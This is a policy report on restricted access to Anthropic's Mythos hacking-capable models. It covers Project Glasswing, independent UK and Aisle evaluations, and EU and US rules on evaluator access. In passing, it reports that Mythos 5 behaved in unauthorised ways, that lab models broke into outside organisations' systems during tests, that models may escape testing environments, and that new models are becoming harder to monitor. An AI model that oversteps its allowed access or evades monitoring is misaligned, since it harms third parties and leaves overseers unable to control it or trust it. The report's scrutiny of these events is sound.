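Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

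Members could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

OpenAI had picked GPT-2's research partners to study the model, while Anthropic picked most of Glasswing's members to repair their own software. That is a sensible way to get software repaired but a poor way to find out whether Anthropic was right about the model. Some members also had business ties to Anthropic. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

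Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reported that Anthropic at first required members to keep their discoveries confidential. The company said members had asked for this. Critics objected that smaller organisations might not hear about threats to their systems, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive to complain. Anthropic then let members share findings with other companies, governments, journalists and the public, as long as they disclosed flaws responsibly.

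The change also helped outsiders judge the model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that Anthropic had given access, reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and that other leading models found some of the same flaws but failed to turn them into working exploits. It also reported many false alarms, especially in software written in C and C++. But Gizmodo complained in *Anthropic Lets Claude Mythos Spread Its Glasswings* that the model was extremely hard to evaluate for anyone without such access.

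### The UK institute's tests

Anthropic gave the model to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as hacking and loss of control. The most informative independent test came from the UK AI Security Institute, which published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

It used two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" challenges, the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, and no model had completed one before April 2025.

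These challenges test skills one at a time, so the institute also built simulated networks in which an attacker must complete a long series of steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

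Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so the result shows little about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

The institute's test networks had no defenders and few of the usual security tools. The model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

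In later tests, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could account for the improvement on The Last Ones, since the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and about 26% to 88% for 6. The successes on Cooling Tower are stronger evidence of improvement because no model had solved it before.

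These results support Anthropic's general claim that the model was unusually good at attacking computers. They don't show whether the model had found thousands of serious flaws in real software, which the institute did not set out to check.

### Aisle's attempt with smaller models

People without access could still test whether other models would find the same flaws. Aisle, a company that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, gave small, cheap models the relevant code from examples that Anthropic had published. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that all eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured prominently. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens.

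The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, because recognizing it requires working out what happens when a number is too large for the space the computer has for it. One of the eight models explained the whole problem, and another explained part of it.

Readers then pointed out that a model might call any code vulnerable if someone asked it to look for vulnerabilities. Aisle responded by giving the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Most of them still reported a flaw. The results for five of the models show how uneven they were:

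| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Explained the OpenBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired FreeBSD code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 runs |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | No | 2 of 3 runs |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | Partly | 0 of 3 runs |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | No | 0 of 3 runs |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | No | 0 of 3 runs |

The biggest limit of the comparison is that Aisle gave the small models some background and one short piece of code that it already knew was the right place to look, while Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a forum commentary, criticises the many sceptics who cited Aisle's results without mentioning how much help the small models had. Fort acknowledged this limit. He also noted that none of the small models came up with the step that made Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit work, which was splitting an attack too long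 for one message across 15 messages.

Aisle then tried to answer the main objection. Fort's *System Over Model* described a simple program that used cheap models to scan the full FreeBSD and OpenBSD code, and reported that it detected the flagship FreeBSD flaw without anyone choosing the code beforehand. For *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent blogger clearbluejar ran Aisle's program on about 50 files with two freely downloadable models. Both models appeared to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first, but a rerun complicated that result.

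APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (August 2026) provided stronger evidence. In it, a researcher reported finding new zero-days with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the freely downloadable GLM 5.1. New flaws are a better test than old ones because nobody can steer a model towards an unknown flaw. The researcher attributed much of the ability to the software that organises the models' work.

These experiments suggest that restricting Mythos Preview did less to keep flaw-finding ability from attackers than Anthropic's announcement implied. They give much less reason to doubt that the model was exceptional at building exploits.

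### Schneier and Lie's criticism

Ten days after the announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier posted *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay he wrote with David Lie, on his blog, Schneier on Security. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly and did not ask it to release the model to everyone, but they complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" and could not judge the decision to withhold it.

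The main omission was the false-alarm rate, meaning how often Mythos Preview reported a flaw in code that had none. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise about 500 false alarms, so only about one warning in 51 will be real. An expert would have to sort through the warnings, and a novice attacker would struggle to use them. A developer could truthfully publish the 10 successes without mentioning the false alarms.

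Anthropic had reported that its contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of them. But another copy of the model had filtered the reports first, and Anthropic sent only the most serious to human reviewers. The figure shows how good the remaining reports were, not how many bad ones the model had produced.

Carlini and colleagues partly addressed the problem of false alarms by concentrating on flaws that corrupt a computer's memory. A standard tool can confirm these automatically by detecting the corruption as the program runs. They had not yet found a false positive among the flaws they confirmed this way in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. No such tool exists for many other kinds of flaw, such as a mistake in how a website checks passwords. Cloudflare's experience suggests that false alarms were a burden in practice, at least for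 users who looked at findings before confirming them.

Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the overall rate of reports that turned out to be wrong. Publishing that rate would hardly have helped attackers.

Schneier and Lie also worried about software that few of Glasswing's members make. They expected Mythos Preview to do best on the kind of code it had seen most in training, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and worst on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could make up for the model's weaknesses, while defenders in that field might have no access to the model. They argued that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community, and that Anthropic was in effect deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure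 to defend first.

They asked for independent audits under internationally coordinated rules, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. The funding matters because this research is expensive. The UK institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks. Ten attempts at that limit would cost $25,000 before discounts at Anthropic's original price for text the model reads, and text the model writes cost five times as much.

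### Letting defenders go first

The argument for Glasswing is that defenders need more time than attackers. Developers need weeks or months to check a reported flaw, write a repair and get users to install it, while an attacker with the same model needs only to find the flaw and exploit it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have started searching for the same thousands of flaws on the same day as defenders. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools had, but thought attackers might have the advantage during the transition.

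In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the original partners had used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so any delay would be temporary. It also wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying and repairing them. This makes the head start more valuable but also means a few months may not be enough.

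Some later evidence supports Anthropic's view of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Particle News' *Anthropic expands restricted Mythos access to roughly 150–200 organizations* relayed that the model had flagged about 23,000 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that reviewers confirmed over 90% of those they sampled. The 90% figure, which bears on false alarms, is closer to what Schneier and Lie had asked for, but it depends on how the sample was chosen.

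Other reports were less favorable. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, wrote that only one of the five issues the model reported in curl, a data transfer program that runs on nearly every device, was a real vulnerability, and a minor one. Fort's company competes with Anthropic in this field, and experts have already examined curl so thoroughly that few easy flaws remain. Still, the gap between 20% and 90% is so large that the rate clearly depends on the software.

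There was a good case for giving defenders a head start, and the independent evidence mostly supports Anthropic's alarm about exploits. But that is a reason to exclude attackers, not independent researchers. Letting a few vetted university teams measure the model's error rate on software they chose would hardly have slowed the patching.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Some were in power, water and healthcare, which partly met Schneier and Lie's concern about neglected industries. All had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* reported that the company declined to name them. Without the names, outsiders could not check whether it had treated similar applicants alike. Anthropic listed "safety testers"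 among its priorities for future rounds.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). At the same time it gave a small group of defenders Mythos 5, which it described as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Soon after the launch, a US export directive interrupted access to both new models.

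Nine weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, Fable gave ordinary researchers black-box access to a model of the same class. They could study its honesty, political bias or behaviour on long tasks without asking permission, but they could not properly measure its hacking ability because Fable's safeguards, like OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex, redirect certain requests to a weaker model. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic began to let the public use the model to look for vulnerabilities but still redirected requests to build exploits.

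People have to apply to use the unrestricted abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two routes to the newest Mythos model, one for security professionals and one for life scientists. It lists the price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

The security route, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, has had three tiers since October:

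| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Test attacks on critical infrastructure | None |

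Individuals have to prove their identity with official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Companies applying for Red Team Access must show that offensive security is part of their work, for instance through staff certifications or a recognised accreditation, and must run background checks. For the top tier, Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier without new approval for current models.

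These criteria are much clearer than anything Anthropic published in April, but they still leave the company considerable discretion. In an October version of the rules, Anthropic listed reasons for rejecting an organisation, including the legal environment it works in and the risk that a government could force it to hand over access. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company.

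### Whether safety researchers and critics qualify

The rules don't exclude critics. Universities and nonprofits can apply as organisations, and an independent security researcher who has publicly criticised Anthropic can apply for Defense Access. But applicants have to describe their security work, and the permitted uses concern protecting software and don't include checking Anthropic's claims about its own models.

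An individual researcher also can't test the claim that mattered most in April, that Mythos Preview could build exploits. Anthropic restricted the model largely for that reason, and exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. A small AI safety group could apply as an organisation but might have no professional hackers on its staff. There is a reasonable security argument for restricting access, and supervised access at Anthropic's offices would be one way to address the security concern.

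According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company has run a separate programme since 2022 that gives selected safety researchers access to Claude, starting before the model was on sale. The Mythos 5.2 page does not list that programme among the ways to get the model. Anthropic has also funded defence, including a $35 million fund for open-source software that it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This funding is useful, but it isn't the funded academic access that Schneier and Lie proposed.

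Even an established government evaluator could lose pre-release access to a developer's models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported in September that Anthropic had not given the UK AI Security Institute the new model to test before release, although similar US organisations did get it. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explained that the institute's earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its defences, and that testing after launch is too late to prompt such changes before customers have the model.

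The timing looked bad because the institute had reported unauthorised behaviour by Mythos 5 only weeks before. A more innocent explanation was that Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations at the time and was working with the US government to extend access abroad. Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving the institute out, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, as it described in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

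## European regulators' wait for access to Mythos

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not announce that an EU body was testing a Mythos model until 10 September. The EU's AI Act covers the most capable models, and the Commission has an AI Office to enforce it, but for most of those five months the Commission could only ask for access.

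### Five months of asking

In May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, but that it was too early to speculate about access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he dodged a question about whether the Commission had requested the model. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, wrote that the Commission had been trying to get access for weeks.

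OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, its hacking model at the time. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, made the offer in a letter in May. He said that companies like his "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer was good publicity while a rival was being criticised, but it also showed that an American developer could share such a model with the EU before any law required it.

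Anthropic may not have been free to do the same. Schaefer reported that Washington had so far opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco at the end of May. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that any final decision on EU access would likely require approval.

There were also reasons to be cautious about giving the AI Office access. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might be trying to give access only to the best testers and keep the risk of leaks low. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with the UK institute, which had a proven record. When a journalist asked how the Commission would protect a model like Mythos, Regnier gave no specifics. These are fair concerns, although an agency can hardly build a record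 of testing restricted models without access to them.

In June, Anthropic invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to use its most powerful Mythos model. The think tank CEPS wrote in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning for a place in Project Glasswing, and listed the agency among the organisations that had the model. The listing was premature, since the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" following a US export ban, as MLex reported in *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

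The United States had lifted its restrictions by 14 July, when Anthropic's Donny Greenberg appeared before a committee of the European Parliament. Greenberg said the company would keep cooperating with the US government to find a sustainable framework for customers and governments around the world, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. ENISA waited about eight more weeks for access to Mythos.

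Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" when he announced in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. He said the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had placed Astra at its Critical level nine days earlier, so a finding of extreme danger did not stop it from sharing the model with a foreign public agency. Regnier did not say whether ENISA had the version with full hacking abilities.

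Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 but still not to the newer Mythos 5.1.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began in August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. In spring 2026 Anthropic could therefore decline to share Mythos without risking a fine. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier as saying that once the powers started, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

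Four articles of the Act matter most here:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from a developer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, request access to it and appoint independent experts to do the work |
| 93 | Require a developer to take measures, for example to reduce a risk |
| 101 | Fine a developer that breaks the rules |

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model for only two purposes, and it must first consult the Board, which represents the member states. The office can check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or it can investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm. It may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's own tests and safeguards.

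A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it acted intentionally or negligently. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists refusing to provide information and giving misleading answers as separate grounds for a fine.

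A separate law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets out the details of access and took effect on 10 August. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. The developer must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation, which would presumably rule out the filters that send ordinary users' hacking requests to a weaker model.

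On paper, this goes far beyond black-box access. It also addresses part of the security objection, because the Commission must check an outside expert's information security before appointing them. But the regulation doesn't set an equivalent test for the Commission's own systems, and the question Regnier left open in May was about those systems.

### Models that nobody sells in the EU

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explained that the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. They apply only if the developer has placed the model on the EU market.

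IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that keeps a model in its laboratory in California therefore has a good argument that the Commission cannot demand access to it.

The exclusion has limits. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, except for models with systemic risk. It is still unclear whether the exclusion applies to a dangerous model that a company uses only on its own premises outside the EU.

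It was hard to say whether Mythos Preview was on the EU market, because Anthropic had not released it generally but did charge Glasswing members for heavier use. If any of those paying members were in the EU, the Commission could argue that it was. The Commission had a stronger case for Mythos 5, because the public Fable 5 used the same underlying model. If Anthropic sold Fable 5 in the EU, it could not easily argue that the underlying model was not on the market there.

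A developer's decision that a model is too dangerous to sell can also weaken the regulator's claim to inspect it, which is a weakness of regulator review as a safeguard. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described exclusion from the EU market as one of the Commission's sanctions, but that threat has little effect on a model that isn't for sale there. The developer's other products give the Commission some leverage, but it cannot lawfully fine a company for withholding a model that the Act doesn't cover.

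Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that these incidents also raised questions about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

### How the Act classifies models

The Act sets its own threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the developer doesn't make the final decision on whether a model has crossed it. A model has systemic risk if it is among the most advanced at the time or has an equivalent impact. Since that is hard to measure, the law presumes it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission says only a handful of companies currently develop such models.

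A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a standard language model at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross it.

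A developer can do this calculation before training starts. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan and allocate their computing power well in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of this rule.

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the rest of the procedure. A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite meeting the compute threshold, but it must prove this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. A developer that wants a designation reconsidered must wait six months and give new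 reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

Here an outside body decides, using a published criterion, and the developer bears the burden of proof. A developer could keep a hacking test inconclusive by running fewer trials or using weaker tools, but the criterion would be hard to manipulate in those ways because neither changes how much compute went into training.

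But a classification based on compute addresses a much broader question than the one in dispute over Mythos. Compute measures the effort that went into a model, so it can't distinguish a model that builds working exploits from an equally large one that doesn't. The classification gives the developer extra duties to assess and reduce risks, but the developer still carries out the assessment. It also doesn't determine whether a company should release a model or to whom, since many models on general sale would have the same classification.

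Schaefer observed in May that the Commission had not yet designated Mythos. A designation would not have helped much at the time. It would have confirmed Anthropic's duties, but the Commission could not fine the company for neglecting them or demand access to the model until August.

### The AI Office's staff and its first questions

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). According to LaCasse, Politico reported in April that officials inside the office thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis.

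McNeil wrote that the EU was adding 38 people. Soares reported that those posts were a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The office can also draw on the Scientific Panel and on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who will support its work on testing models.

SaferAI and other groups had urged the Commission to use its powers early. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that such a small staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Political backlash may be a bigger constraint than staff size. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences.

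On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

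In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the AI Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, linked the requests to the hacking incidents and reported that the office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient. Asking about external evaluation is useful because a regulator can find out whom a developer turned away, while outsiders rarely can.

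The Commission followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. As of late November, the Commission was publicly using Article 91, but there was no public sign that it had used Article 92 to gain access to a model.

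### Why access came in September

The Commission's new powers may have helped ENISA get access, though the timing doesn't prove it. ENISA's access became public 39 days after the powers began, and Regnier had said in May that the Commission would use them. A company that expects a binding demand has a reason to agree before it receives one.

But Anthropic had already invited ENISA in June, when the company could still refuse access without penalty. The meetings, and perhaps the embarrassing comparison with OpenAI, better explain the invitation. Anthropic was also expanding Glasswing to other countries at the time, so the invitation may have been part of that expansion and had little to do with the Commission.

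US policy best explains why the invitation did not lead to access at first, since the Commission linked the delay to the export ban. It explains the eight-week wait after the ban ended only if Anthropic still needed the US government's informal agreement. That is more plausible because ENISA was excluded from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was then offering only to US organisations. If the AI Act had been the main reason ENISA got access, it would probably have secured access to the newer model too.

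Access went to ENISA, whose job is to help defend Europe's computer systems, but the powers in Article 92 belong to the Commission and its AI Office. Nieuws.nl described ENISA as testing the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. The agency could learn a good deal about Mythos 5 this way, but such testing is closer to what a Glasswing partner does than to checking whether Anthropic's safety claims are true.

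The most likely explanation is that the Commission obtained the invitation through negotiation and that US restrictions delayed it. The powers the Commission gained in August may have helped end the wait sooner. This explanation is tentative because key records are not public. The Commission's letters to Anthropic would show whether it ever invoked Article 92, and Anthropic's dealings with Washington would show when the company was free to act. OpenAI is also an imperfect comparison, because Anthropic had clashed with the US government over military uses of its models and may have had less freedom to act without permission.

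The powers could matter for the next model even if they did not help ENISA. Voluntary access can lapse with each release, as the UK institute found with Mythos 5.1. A regulator with a legal right to access can ask again and fine a developer that refuses, provided the law covers the model.

### What independent researchers gain

ENISA's access did not directly help a university team that wanted to measure Mythos 5's error rate. The AI Act doesn't require developers to open their models to researchers in general. The main way for outsiders to get access under the Act is through the Commission, which can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation.

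That route has advantages. The Commission chooses the experts, either from the Scientific Panel or from outside it, usually through an open call. The developer can only submit reasoned objections, so it could not keep out a critic just because it disliked their work. The appointed expert could also get much deeper access than any of Anthropic's public programmes offers.

The conditions are strict, though. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it may count against some of the most experienced evaluators, who learned to test restricted models by working with the companies that make them. Experts must also keep sensitive information confidential, and the regulation gives them no right to publish their findings, so they could help the Commission overrule a developer without other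 researchers learning why.

In October, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reported on the AI Office's plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. If the office published the scores, developers would find it harder to reject a well-qualified critic as unsuitable, or to present a weak or dependent evaluator as a serious check.

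The office has also invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access inside a company. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks what these evaluators should be able to publish, whether they should be able to disclose what access the developer refused, on what grounds a developer might redact or delay their reports, and how a report should show that something is missing. The office is collecting opinions for now, and developers don't have to accept the participants' recommendations.

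## Executive Order 14409: a government threshold that is secret

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave an intelligence agency the job of deciding which AI models are unusually good at hacking. The US threshold is classified, whereas the EU publishes the threshold above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

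### What Section 3 says

Section 3, as it appears in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave a group of departments 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure hacking ability and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

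- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination and must consult several other officials. The wording does not make clear whether the director sets the threshold or decides whether each model has crossed it. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien took it to mean that the director decides which models are covered.

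Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or any other compulsory permission to develop or release a model. However, Section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the government used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

The 30-day period in the order ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, although some news reports describe it as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so a researcher with an ordinary account could wait much longer than 30 days.

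### An outside decision without public criteria

The order is a form of external adjudication, because the NSA, which has no product to sell, decides which models meet the threshold. But outsiders know even less about the NSA's criteria than about a company's. OpenAI publishes its definition of a Critical model, whereas the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. It also doesn't require the NSA to name the models it has designated, so the public may never learn whether Astra, for example, is one of them.

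The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model would meet the threshold, and that the public would not get the usual chance to comment on a federal standard.

The NSA can assess a model only if the developer volunteers it, and the order attaches no duties to a designation. A developer could learn that its model was covered and release it to everyone the next day without violating the order.

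The order does little for independent evaluators. The departments may share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but nobody has a right to see them. Trusted partners are chosen to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which suits a bank or a power company better than a university team checking a developer's claims. Theo Bearman, an expert quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, saw no apparent role for independent third parties in the benchmarking. He proposed access standards that would let qualified outsiders run tests, partly because the government might not keep up with the number of new models.

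### The framework that the White House kept private

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not release it. The order had classified the benchmarking process, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

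Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and various smaller companies also attended a White House discussion of the framework the next day. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. More than a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House still had not published the document.

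Some of the framework's contents reached the press anyway. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition. The government asked for models as close to launch as possible. During the review, developers would reportedly keep a model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it.

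That last rule would reduce the risk from a company using a dangerous model internally before anyone has checked it. It could also interrupt outside evaluations. A developer that has to keep its own staff away from a model is unlikely to let outside evaluators continue testing it, unless the framework makes an exception for them.

The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that this could hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. But the exclusion frees them from a review that may be slow and expensive, and some observers thought being exempt would help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

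The critics disagreed about what was wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, saw a licensing regime emerging in secret. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work.

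### What a developer, a customer or a legislator should be able to learn

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, De Mooy (2026) proposed judging the framework, even while it was secret, by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. She accepted that the government could reasonably review models before release and keep some technical details classified.

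| Question | What De Mooy wants | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of ability, standard of evidence and process | A classified threshold |
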